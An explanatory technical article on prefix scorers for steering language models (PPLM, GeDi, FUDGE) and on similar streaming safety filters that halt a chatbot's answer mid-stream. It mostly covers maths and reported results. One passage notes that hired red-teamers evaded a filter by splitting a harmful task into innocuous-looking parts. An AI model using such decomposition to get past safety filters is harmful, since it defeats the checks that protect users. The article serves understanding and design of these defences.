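# Prefix scorers in controlled text generation and the streaming safety filters that resemble them

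## What it means to score an unfinished text

A prefix scorer is a model that reads the prefix of a text, meaning every token from the first to the current one, and returns a number for some attribute, such as toxicity (insults, slurs, threats and the like). From 2020 on, researchers used small prefix scorers to steer large language models towards a topic or a formal register, or away from toxic language, without changing the models' weights. Since 2025, developers have built very similar scorers into safety filters, which score a chatbot's answer as it streams to the user and cut it off when the score gets too high. Both uses require judging a text before it is complete. The filters may descend from the steering methods, or two groups may have independently solved the same problem in similar ways.

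### How a text comes about

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is therefore a product of single steps:

$$P(x_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

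Each token is final before the next one exists, and the procedure has no step for going back to revise.

An attribute classifier normally takes a finished text, such as a complete comment or review, and returns the probability that the text has the attribute. Each text in its training data has one full-sequence label, which does not show where in the text the attribute appears. For example, in *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) trained a single-layer toxicity classifier on data from a public competition for detecting toxic comments.

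In principle, these two parts are enough to produce controlled text, by generating complete texts and discarding those the classifier rejects. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this can be very inefficient. If one text in a thousand has the wanted attribute, the method discards 999 for every one it keeps. When the text is streamed, the user has also already read it by the time it is complete. Both problems are reasons to apply the classifier earlier, to the prefix.

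An unfinished text is hard to score because one prefix can have many completions. "You are a complete" can continue with "idiot" or "mystery to me", and no analysis of those four words can determine which, because the deciding token has not been sampled yet.

### What the number is supposed to mean

A prefix scorer can have a content target, where the correct score depends on whether the text so far already has a given attribute, or an outcome target, where the correct score is the probability that the finished text will have it.

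If the sentence "You are a complete idiot" is cut after "complete", the content target is 0 because nothing toxic has appeared. If half of the likely completions are insults, the outcome target is 0.5. If the cut comes after "idiot" instead, the content target is 1. The outcome target also rises, perhaps to 0.9, but it need not reach 1, because the text could continue "... my brother used to say, and it took me years to stop believing him", and a person labelling the whole text might well judge it non-toxic.

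*Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents the streaming filter StreamGuard, illustrates the same distinction with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". A filter that looks for the first explicitly unsafe prefix may still label this one "safe", while a forecast of harm should already be high. The paper defines the forecast's target as the harmfulness a safety judge would assign to the completed response, averaged over plausible continuations.

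That average depends on which model writes the continuation. The bomb prefix will get a low outcome target if the base model (the language model being controlled) tends to break off and refuse, and a high one if the base model has no safety training. An outcome scorer trained on one model's continuations may therefore be inaccurate for another's, whereas a content score does not depend on which model continues the text.

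The easiest way to train a scorer to predict the outcome is to copy each text's final label onto all its prefixes. *Predict, Don't React* objects that this marks harmless openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe text starts with them. That is true for any single unsafe text, but in a large collection "The" also opens plenty of safe texts. A scorer fitted to all of them should give "The" a score near the share of those texts that are unsafe, which is what an outcome target calls for. The objection is stronger when the collection is small or lopsided. If half the training texts are harmful by design, the scorer learns an unsafe share that the base model would never produce in ordinary use.

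### Steering, selecting, stopping

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to steer a model with a prefix score. The more common one, reweighting, uses the score to raise or lower the probability of each candidate for the next token. Suppose the base model has only three candidates after "You are a complete", and the scorer returns the chance that the finished text will not be toxic for each one. The software multiplies each candidate's probability by its score, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

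| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a non-toxic ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| mystery | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| beginner | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On these invented numbers, the chance of a toxic text falls from 50% to 18%, and "idiot" remains possible. The scorer had to judge three prefixes, each extending the current one by a single token, and at most one of them will be used. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so scoring every possible next token would mean judging that many prefixes at each step.

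Blockwise selection is coarser. The base model writes several short continuations, the scorer rates each, and the software keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. The illustration in Mudgal and colleagues' paper has four continuations of four tokens each, so the scorer runs four times for every four tokens kept. The reader waits for one block at a time, whereas choosing among complete answers would mean waiting for all of them to finish.

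The safety filters use halting. The scorer rates the single prefix written so far, and the answer ends if the score crosses a threshold. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which guards the chatbot model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, works this way and cannot undo a decision to stop. Halting needs far fewer scores than reweighting, but those scores must be accurate in absolute terms. If a scorer estimates every candidate's chance of a harmless ending at half its true value, the rescaling step in the table cancels the error, but a filter that compared the same scores to a threshold would stop many harmless answers.

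### Weighted decoding

For some years before the scorers of 2020, researchers had been adding bonuses and penalties to a model's word scores, a method called weighted decoding. *Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a poetry generator that adds each candidate word's log-probability to a weighted sum of features: whether the word is on a list of curse words, whether it alliterates with the previous word, how long it is, and how positive it is. A user can reduce cursing by moving a slider. These features take very little computation because each one depends on a single word and, at most, a quick check of the words before it.

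Word features can only approximate attributes that belong to a whole utterance, such as whether it asks a question. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) used word features to control a chatbot, including how often it asked questions, which the paper approximated with a list of question words. Penalising those words also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and rewarding them could produce a bare string of question words. The paper also controlled specificity by favouring rare words. A moderate weight gave sensible replies, but a high weight gave gibberish in what looks like several languages.

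*Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018) replaced the word lists with four trained classifiers, or discriminators, which read the continuation so far and judged its repetition, contradiction, relevance and style. At each step the system held ten unfinished texts and extended each with the ten words that the language model ranked highest. It then ran the discriminators on the resulting hundred candidates and sampled ten to keep, based on their combined score. Holtzman and colleagues trained most of the discriminators on prefixes because the discriminators would have to judge prefixes.

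Holtzman and colleagues made an exception for contradiction. The ending of a sentence can easily reverse whether it contradicts an earlier one, so that discriminator scored only complete sentences, and the system kept the previous score until the next full stop. On hotel reviews it was the weakest of the four discriminators. Human judges preferred text steered by it alone in 39% of comparisons and preferred the plain model's text in 41%; for the repetition discriminator, the figures were 50% and 27%. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that the training data was too unlike hotel reviews and that the score suffered from changing only when a sentence ended. The experiment does not separate these two causes. Still, contradiction is an early example of an attribute that a prefix does not reveal, and waiting for the full stop made the score reliable but delayed it.

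The method takes a lot of computation because it has many candidates to score. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, a paper on a less computationally demanding way of reweighting, note that the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens scored, and that an ordinary classifier would need one pass for every token in the vocabulary. Holtzman and colleagues limited the computation by considering only ten words per text from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a discriminator could not promote a suitable word that the language model had ranked eleventh.

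Weighted decoding also gave weak control. Dathathri and colleagues built a weighted-decoding baseline for their own experiments, and human judges found the intended sentiment in 18.9% of its texts, compared with 19.3% for the unsteered model. Because this was a rival's implementation, it may understate what the approach could do, but *What makes a good conversation?* had already reported that weighted decoding produces odd text when the control weight is set high.

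### PPLM: changing the model's state

Dathathri and colleagues took another route with their Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM. They left the output probabilities alone at first and changed what the model computes them from. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, stores a set of numbers for every past token and consults them when it predicts the next one. PPLM adjusts these stored numbers before each new token, in four steps:

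1. The base model runs forward, and an attribute classifier reads its internal representation of the text and returns the probability of the attribute.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient, that is, the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would raise that probability fastest.
3. PPLM shifts the numbers in that direction, with a counterweight that holds the predictions close to those of the unmodified model. It repeats the cycle three to ten times.
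4. The model predicts again from the shifted numbers, PPLM blends the result with the original prediction, and the software draws a token.

The base model is a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, and its weights never change. The classifier can be tiny, with about a thousand parameters per attribute.

For sentiment, the gradient steps raised the share of texts with the intended tone from 19.3% to 39.6%, while human ratings of fluency dropped from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Drawing several unsteered texts and keeping the one with the best classifier score reached 41.5% with no loss of fluency. Combining the two methods reached 73.7%. The toxicity results depended heavily on the prompt. With trigger strings designed to provoke racist output, the toxic share fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With plain prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, it fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from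 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

PPLM was also slow. Krause and colleagues timed it on the largest GPT-2 model at 3.116 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 seconds for the model alone. A 256-token passage would take about 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds.

Dathathri and colleagues trained PPLM's sentiment classifier on whole sentences but used it on fragments, greedily improving the text as it would stand after one more token. Yang and Klein, whose own scorer forecasts the finished text, tested PPLM on completing rhymed couplets from 154 opening lines by Shakespeare and recorded a success rate of zero. They attributed this to PPLM's predictors for metre and rhyme, which were very poor to begin with, rather than to greedy scoring. They guessed that the last layer of GPT-2 does not hold information about metre and rhyme in a form that a small classifier can easily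 extract.

### Rules that a prefix can break

Hafez would have had no difficulty with those couplets. Before it writes a word, it builds a finite-state acceptor that encodes all the word sequences that keep the metre and end the line with the rhyme word. The language model can choose only from these sequences. Yang and Klein mention this in a footnote and call attributes like metre and rhyme "prefix-checkable", meaning that a system can guarantee success by never choosing a word that immediately violates the rule. Their counterexamples are topic and formality. A text about space, for instance, may go three sentences without mentioning space, without any one of them breaking a rule.

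Toxicity can be checked only partly from a prefix. A rule against listed slurs is as easy to enforce as metre, and the curse-word feature in Hafez is a soft version of such a rule. But much of what people label toxic can't be judged without the text that follows. "You are a complete" breaks no rule, and even if an insult comes next, the writer may be quoting it and go on to condemn it.

A single word rarely reveals that instructions are dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* grades answers to a question about a biological toxin with a twelve-item checklist that includes a fine mesh strainer and a labelled container. Some of the people hired to attack the paper's filter exploited this by breaking a harmful task into innocuous-looking parts. But a later sentence cannot withdraw instructions the way it can withdraw an insult, because a reader who has seen the first four steps of a recipe still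 has them after a disclaimer.

*Kelp* (2025), another paper on a streaming filter, turns this into a design rule. Harmfulness should be "prefix-monotone", meaning that once a prefix is unsafe, later tokens should not change the assessment back to safe. The paper derives the rule from the policy of stopping at the first harmful content. The rule is consistent as a policy, but as a description of language it fits a weapon recipe much better than a quoted insult. It also doesn't specify the token at which a series of harmless-looking steps becomes unsafe, and a full-sequence label does not contain that information.

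## GeDi: scoring every possible next token with two small language models

GeDi, short for generative discriminator, also learns from full-sequence labels. Krause and colleagues still get a score for every token because they train a language model instead of a classifier. The model is class-conditional, which means that a control code in front of the text, such as "positive" or "negative", sets which kind of text it predicts. Running it on the same prefix with each code gives two sets of next-token probabilities. A token that is far more likely under the unwanted code is evidence that the text belongs to the unwanted class.

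GeDi's two small language models are one network, the guide, used twice. In the main experiments, the guide is a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, and the base model is GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion. The guide has to split text into the same tokens as the base model, but otherwise it needs only the base model's next-token probabilities.

### From two predictions to one score

Write $c$ for the wanted class and $\bar{c}$ for the unwanted one. Under each code, the probability of a prefix is the product of the guide's predictions for its tokens. Bayes' rule turns the two products into the probability that the prefix belongs to the wanted class:

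$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{1:j-1}, c)}{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{1:j-1}, c) + P(\bar{c})\prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{1:j-1}, \bar{c})}$$

If the two classes are equally common, the score depends only on each token's likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the wanted code divided by its probability under the unwanted code. If $R$ is the product of these ratios, the score is $R/(1+R)$.

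For example, a three-token prefix might have ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The first token is equally likely in wanted and unwanted text, the second is half as likely in wanted text as in unwanted text, and the third is a fifth as likely. Then $R = 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and $P(\text{wanted})$ is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

To score the candidates for the fourth token, GeDi reuses the value of $R$ for the first three tokens and multiplies it by each candidate's ratio. One pass under each code gives the numbers needed to compute these ratios for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

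An ordinary classifier would need 50,257 passes, one for each candidate next token, because the candidate has to be part of its input. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) uses a decoder-only transformer, whose output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a single pass scores every prefix of a given text. Each candidate next token, however, produces a different text. A classifier can reuse its work on the shared prefix, but it still has to process each candidate separately.

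*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) counts this as GeDi's advantage over classifiers like Yang and Klein's, which score only the tokens the base model ranks highest. It also suggests a reason to prefer a classifier, using the deliberately trivial example of whether a text's first word is "The". A classifier only has to learn how often that happens, and after the first token it can return 0 or 1 for the rest of the text. GeDi's two sets of predictions would have to agree on every later token, because any accidental disagreement between them changes the score.

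### Whose continuations the score predicts

Neither set of predictions looks ahead, so the Bayes score can seem to judge only what the prefix already contains. In fact it has an outcome target. Suppose the training data holds 1,000 wanted and 1,000 unwanted comments, and "You are a complete" opens two of the wanted ones and eight of the unwanted ones. A perfectly trained guide gives this prefix a probability of 0.002 under one code and 0.008 under the other, and Bayes' rule returns 0.2. That is exactly the share of those ten comments that ended up with the wanted label. In general, with $y$ running over every way a text in the training corpus completes the prefix,

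$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{corpus}}(y \mid x_{1:t})\, P(c \mid x_{1:t}, y)$$

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which presents another steering method, accordingly lists GeDi among the methods that estimate how likely future text is to have an attribute. In GeDi's formula, the future text is the continuations found in the training comments, and the base model does not appear. If GPT2-XL would turn "You are a complete" into an insult only half the time, the correct outcome score for GPT2-XL is 0.5, but a perfect guide still returns 0.2.

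The mix of labels in the corpus also affects the score. For detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. If nine comments in ten were non-toxic, the same two likelihoods, 0.002 and 0.008, would give a score of 0.69. The mix never changes the order of the candidates, so it matters mainly for rules that compare a score to a fixed number.

In the sentiment experiments, a guide trained on film reviews worked well on book text. Krause and colleagues used it to steer GPT2-XL as it continued the openings of 50 book chapters. On a five-point scale of positivity, annotators gave the unguided text 3.18, the text steered towards positive 3.65 and the text steered towards negative 1.98. They thought that 2% of the positive texts and 7% of the negative ones resembled film reviews, compared with 61% and 65% when the guide wrote the text itself. The difference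 comes from dividing the guide's predictions for one sentiment by its predictions for the other. A word like "cinematic" is more common in both positive and negative film reviews, so its ratio stays near 1 and the guide's preference for it cancels out. Only habits that both classes share cancel out in this way, so if the unwanted texts in a corpus also happen to be about one subject, the ratios will penalise that subject.

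### Dividing by length

GeDi does not use the exact Bayes score because Krause and colleagues found that on long texts it drifts to 0 or 1 for every candidate and no longer helps choose among them. For example, if $R$ is a million after a long run of inoffensive text, even a candidate that is a hundred times more likely under the unwanted code leaves the score at 0.9999. Some of this confidence is also unjustified, because small errors in the guide's predictions multiply along with the real evidence.

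Their remedy is to raise both likelihoods to the power $\alpha/t$, where $t$ is the length of the prefix and $\alpha$ is a scale that the guide learns in training:

$$P_\alpha(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t} + P(\bar{c})\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})^{\alpha/t}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and equal classes, the three-token example now uses the cube root of 0.1, which is 0.46, and the score rises from 0.09 to 0.32. The evidence is the same, but the score now measures its strength per token, whereas Bayes' rule uses its total strength.

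A toy example from a blog post by Krause and colleagues also shows the difference. The sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" has an average loss (negative log probability) of 2.4 per token under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one. Counted as eight tokens, it gets an exact score of 0.98. After the division, with $\alpha = 1$, it gets 0.62.

After this step, the score is no longer the share of matching texts in the corpus that turned out well. Suppose 97 neutral tokens, each with a ratio of 1, follow the three in the example. They carry no information about the class, so the exact score stays at 0.09, but the divided score rises to 0.49. If instead every token in a text has a ratio of 0.9, the exact score falls to about 0.00003 over a hundred tokens as evidence accumulates, while the divided score is 0.47 at every length.

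The learned $\alpha$ can correct the general level of confidence, but not for all prefix lengths at once. If $\alpha$ is larger than 1, the score is more extreme than Bayes' rule gives on prefixes shorter than $\alpha$ tokens, where the exponent exceeds 1, and less extreme on longer ones.

### Training on whole texts

The training loss has two parts. The generative part, $\mathcal{L}_g$, rewards the guide for predicting each token under the text's own label. If text $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, its average loss per token is

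$$g_i = -\frac{\log P(x^{(i)}_{1:T_i} \mid c^{(i)})}{T_i}$$

and $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the mean of $g_i$ over all $N$ labelled texts.

The discriminative part uses the length-divided score and rewards the guide for assigning the right label to the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\alpha(c^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}_{1:T_i})$$

A setting $\lambda$ mixes them into $\lambda\mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_d$. At $\lambda = 1$ the guide is a plain class-conditional language model.

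The discriminative part evaluates the score only at the last position, $T_i$, where the text is complete, even though steering uses the score at every token. The generative part covers every position, but it trains the guide to predict tokens, so the guide's prefix scores are good only to the extent that those predictions are accurate. Krause and colleagues report that adding the discriminative part makes the guide a more accurate classifier but a worse predictor of text.

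The discriminative part improves steering on some tasks but not others. For news topics, a separate classifier found the intended topic in 74% of texts generated with the discriminative part ($\lambda = 0.8$) and 61% of those generated without it ($\lambda = 1$). For sentiment, the guide without the discriminative part had the stronger effect in both directions. Its texts scored 3.85 for positivity when steered positive and 1.85 when steered negative, though 16% of the negative texts resembled film reviews. Making the guide better at classifying finished texts therefore did not reliably make it better at steering generation.

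### From a score to the next token

GeDi reweights in the same way as the table in the previous section, but with an exponent $\omega$ on the score:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, c) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\; P_\alpha(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

Here $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the base model's probability. With $\omega = 1$ this is ordinary reweighting. Krause and colleagues set $\omega$ to 30, which turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. For a candidate scored 0.45, the factor from its score is 4% of the factor for a candidate scored 0.50.

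Such a high exponent makes more sense because GeDi divides the scores by length, so one token can hardly move the average of a long text. With $\alpha = 1$, suppose a candidate follows neutral text and is ten times more likely under the unwanted code than under the desired one. It keeps about 3% of a neutral candidate's weight if it is the tenth token, but 71% if it is the hundredth. A larger learned $\alpha$ would delay this loss of control but not prevent it.

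A filter then ranks the vocabulary by score and keeps the top candidates until their reweighted probabilities $P_w$ add up to at least $\rho$, which Krause and colleagues set to 0.2. It also keeps every candidate with a score above a threshold $\tau$ of 0.8, and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. Suppose three candidates have scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 and reweighted probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75. The first two probabilities add up to 0.25, so the filter removes the third candidate, even though it had a 75% chance of being chosen. If the third candidate had scored 0.81, it would have ranked first and the filter would have kept it.

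The threshold $\tau$ is the only part of GeDi that needs accurate absolute scores, and dividing by length makes them harder to get. With $\alpha = 1$, a score exceeds 0.8 only if the tokens are, on average, more than four times as likely under the wanted code. Ordinary text rarely meets this condition, so the threshold probably has little effect unless the learned $\alpha$ is well above 1.

When using GeDi for detoxification, Krause and colleagues saw the guide push GPT2-XL to end its texts early, because the guide could not classify an unfinished text as non-toxic. They added a bias of 2 to compensate.

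We should expect this from an outcome score. A prefix's exact score must equal the average of the exact scores one token later, weighted by how often the corpus continues the prefix each way. Suppose a harmless prefix scores 0.90, one comment in ten stops there, and a comment that stops there is non-toxic with probability 0.99. The other continuations must then average 0.89, since any of them may still turn toxic. Raising the scores to the power 30 turns that gap of 0.10 into a 24-fold advantage for stopping. The steering goes wrong even though every score is correct, because the objective gives no value to a longer answer.

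### Speed and the detoxification test

GPT2-XL took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi and 0.060 seconds without guidance, an increase of a little under 60%. With PPLM it took 3.116 seconds, about 33 times as long as with GeDi. Krause and colleagues put PPLM's extra computation at nearly 2,000% in their blog post, but the timings in their preprint imply about 5,000%.

For the detoxification test, Krause and colleagues trained guides on the Jigsaw comments, which come from a public competition where "toxic" covers profanity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. They cut prompts of at least 30 characters from toxic comments held out of training. A separate toxicity classifier rated each prompt, and they kept those on which it was less confident, to get openings that invite aggression without being openly toxic. GPT2-XL then continued the prompts, always taking the highest-ranked token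 after a penalty for repetition. Human annotators rated 100 samples per model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

| Model | Toxicity (1–3) | Linguistic quality (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unguided | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, both losses ($\lambda = 0.6$) | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GeDi, generative loss only ($\lambda = 1$) | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Since the lowest possible rating is 1, the guides removed 62% and 71% of the measurable toxicity. Both reductions were statistically significant. The rise in quality to 3.44 was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The 0.04 difference in toxicity between the two guides is too small to rank them.

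One sample in the blog post shows that changing a word or two can redirect a text. Without guidance, GPT-2 continues "You should just kill" with "yourself". With GeDi, it writes "this one", and the passage goes on to describe assigning players to team captains in a spreadsheet.

The test is small, and its conditions favour the guide. The prompts come from the same collection of comments as the training data, so the continuations in that data should be a relatively good stand-in for what might follow. The averages also don't show how severe the toxicity was. A score of 1.45 could mean 45 mildly toxic texts in a hundred, or about 22 clearly toxic ones. The test doesn't compare GeDi with a rival method, so GeDi's measured advantage over PPLM is in speed and sentiment control. These figures come from the 2020 preprint by Krause and colleagues; the conference version appeared in the Findings of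 EMNLP in November 2021.

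## FUDGE: predicting how a text will turn out

GeDi computes its score from a language model trained to predict tokens. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) instead trains a classifier to produce the score directly. Yang and Klein give the classifier a prefix and train it to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute.

Write $a$ for the wanted attribute, for instance that the text is clean. Steering needs the probability of each next token given the prefix and given that the finished text will have $a$. Bayes' rule expresses this through two quantities that are easier to get:

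$$P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, a) = \frac{P(a \mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P(a \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the results, and FUDGE's rule is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

The scorer supplies the first factor and the base model supplies the second.

With exact scores, this rule produces the same texts as generating complete texts and discarding the ones without the attribute. Each step multiplies the base model's probability by the new prefix's score and divides it by the old prefix's score. Over a whole text, all the scores in between cancel:

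$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(a \mid x_{1:t})}{P(a \mid x_{1:t-1})} = \frac{P(a \mid x_{1:T})}{P(a)}$$

A finished text that lacks the attribute gets probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. Yang and Klein note that they could strengthen the control by multiplying the scorer's output by a constant, as GeDi does with its exponent of 30. They chose not to because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

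### One step worked through

Suppose the base model is choosing among three candidates, A, B and C, and the scorer estimates the chance of a clean completion after each.

| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a clean completion | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

If the base model continued without steering after this step, the chance of a clean text would rise from 45% to 66%. Steering the later steps too would raise it further. With exact scores, it would reach 100%, because any token that finally makes the text toxic has a score of zero.

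The three products sum to 0.45, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The sum is also the prefix's score before any candidate is added, because every clean completion must begin with A, B or C. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. For any attribute or reward that depends on the finished text, the ideal prefix score is the average final score over everything the base model might write next. Up to a constant factor, it also equals the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. GeDi's exact score obeys the same relation, but with the training corpus in place of the base model.

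This gives a way to check a scorer without labels. If it scores the prefix at 0.70 but the candidates at 0.45 on average, at least one of its scores is wrong. FUDGE uses that average only for rescaling, whereas a halting filter would depend on its value.

### Training on every prefix

The training data consists of finished texts, each labelled as a whole. Yang and Klein cut each text into all its prefixes and give every prefix that text's label. A clean text of 30 tokens becomes 30 training examples, all labelled clean, including the one that contains only the first token.

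To see what the scorer learns from these labels, take one prefix that opens many training texts, and let $p$ be the share of them that are clean. If the scorer returns $s$ for this prefix, its average loss there is

$$\ell(s) = -p\log s - (1-p)\log(1-s)$$

The slope of this loss is $-p/s + (1-p)/(1-s)$, which is zero only when $s = p$. Suppose ten texts begin with "You are a complete" and two of them are clean. A score of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69 and a score of 0.05 gives 0.64, but a score of 0.2 gives 0.50, the lowest possible. The loss is therefore lowest when the scorer returns the share of completions that have the attribute, even though no single training example contains that share.

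This argument holds only if the same prefix occurs many times. Most prefixes longer than a few words occur once, with a single label, so a scorer that memorised them would return 0 or 1. The method depends on the network giving similar prefixes similar scores, so that each score reflects the share across texts with comparable openings. This is one reason the predictor is only approximate.

The share also depends on where the completions come from. For two of their three tasks, Yang and Klein trained the scorers on 10 million texts sampled from GPT2-Medium, which was also the base model. Those scorers estimate how GPT2-Medium would finish a text, as the derivation requires. For the third task they used sentences written by people, so the scorer estimates how a person would finish a sentence, as GeDi's guide does.

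A user can replace the base model with any other that splits text into the same tokens, which Yang and Klein count as an advantage. The software will run unchanged, but the scores will still describe the old model's continuations.

### Completing Shakespeare's couplets

The main test used the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line of a couplet, each system had to write a second line in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed) that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A program checked all three properties with a pronouncing dictionary.

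Yang and Klein trained separate scorers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. They took passages of roughly 10 to 30 syllables from the GPT2-Medium samples and removed up to ten syllables from the end of each, and each scorer learned to predict its property in the missing text. The rhyme scorer also received the wanted rhyme sound and the number of syllables left. At each step, the software multiplied the three scores, on the assumption that the properties are independent. The samples contained practically no correct couplets, so the system had to write them by combining properties it had learned separately.

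| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT2-Medium, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

Grammaticality is the probability that a separate classifier gives to the text being grammatical. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as fine-tuning, but its lines were less grammatical and had higher perplexity than those of the unsteered model. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since GPT2-Medium rarely writes rhyming pentameter and any system that succeeds must choose words to which the model gives low probability. Shakespeare's own success rate is only 0.45, mostly because the checker rejects loose rhymes,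 archaic pronunciations and words missing from the dictionary.

One successful line shows how predicting the outcome helps. The first line ended in "fear", and FUDGE continued with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." After "That's", the line had seven syllables. Writing "clear" next would have completed the rhyme but left the line two syllables short. By writing "pretty" first, FUDGE put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. A scorer that checked only whether the line already rhymed would not have favored "pretty".

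PPLM is a weak baseline here because its predictors are poor, and metre and rhyme can both be checked on a prefix. The couplets show that a learned scorer can steer a text early enough to satisfy a difficult rule, but not how well it scores attributes that people have to label.

### Topic and formality

The topic test came closer to that. For each of seven topics, such as space or politics, the systems received a list of related words and continued 20 neutral openings, three times each. FUDGE's scorer predicted whether a given word from the list would appear in the rest of the text. It ignored listed words that had already appeared, so that the text would stay on topic after the first mention. In one sample about space, FUDGE generated "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" was not on the list, but it led naturally to the listed word "Earth".

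Yang and Klein measured success by counting the distinct words in each text that came from a second, hidden list of related words. FUDGE's texts contained 0.59 of these on average, PPLM's 0.48 and the unsteered model's 0.22. The difference between FUDGE and PPLM was only just significant (p = 0.04), but human judges saw a larger one. In a direct comparison, they marked 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic and 45% of PPLM's, and rated their fluency similarly. A simple form of weighted decoding, which added a fixed bonus to every listed word, often repeated the list. Judges rated its fluency 2.50 out of 5 and FUDGE's 4.21.

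For formality, the base model translated transcripts of casual Spanish conversations into English, and FUDGE steered it towards a more formal style. With a translation model already tuned on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score only from 0.41 to 0.48, and many of the changes just corrected punctuation or capital letters. The translations kept their meaning, and their BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, went from 22.03 to 22.18. Translating first and then rewriting with a separate style model raised formality to 0.97 but cut the BLEU score to 9.63.

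Yang and Klein did not test detoxification. They mention it only in a section on ethics, as an example of a beneficial use of controlled generation.

Two years later, *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) tested FUDGE on toxicity as a baseline for another steering method. The base model was OPT-6.7B, and the scorer was a related model about a fiftieth of its size. FUDGE lowered the average toxicity score from 0.152 to 0.128 on 1,000 random prompts, but only from 0.375 to 0.355, a 5% reduction, on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the collection. The scorer may have judged the prompt and the continuation as one text, which would explain the weaker result. A text that opens with abuse counts as toxic whatever comes next, so the scorer would give every candidate nearly the same low chance of a non-toxic result, and reweighting would change almost nothing. The topic scorer avoided a similar problem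 by considering only the words still to come.

### What the method can't guarantee

FUDGE does not guarantee that a text will have the desired attribute because, according to Yang and Klein, its predictor is approximate and the software scores only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest.

The limit of 200 saves computation, and FUDGE's scorers are small enough to make 200 separate scores per token practical. Each of the three tests took at most 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while PPLM needed a few hours for the topic test. The limit also seems to reduce success only slightly. When Yang and Klein varied it in the topic test, success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

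The predictor's approximation error is the more serious limitation. An exact scorer gives zero to a token that makes the desired attribute impossible, but a trained one might give it 0.02, so the token can still be chosen. These risks add up over a long text. If each step had a 1% chance of choosing such a token, about 55% of 80-token texts would contain at least one.

When Pei and colleagues used FUDGE to try to reduce gender bias in pronoun choice, their measure of bias stayed at 0.201. They suspected that the scorer had failed to learn a subtle attribute from only 792 training examples. If a scorer cannot tell the candidates apart, it gives them similar scores, and reweighting barely changes their probabilities.

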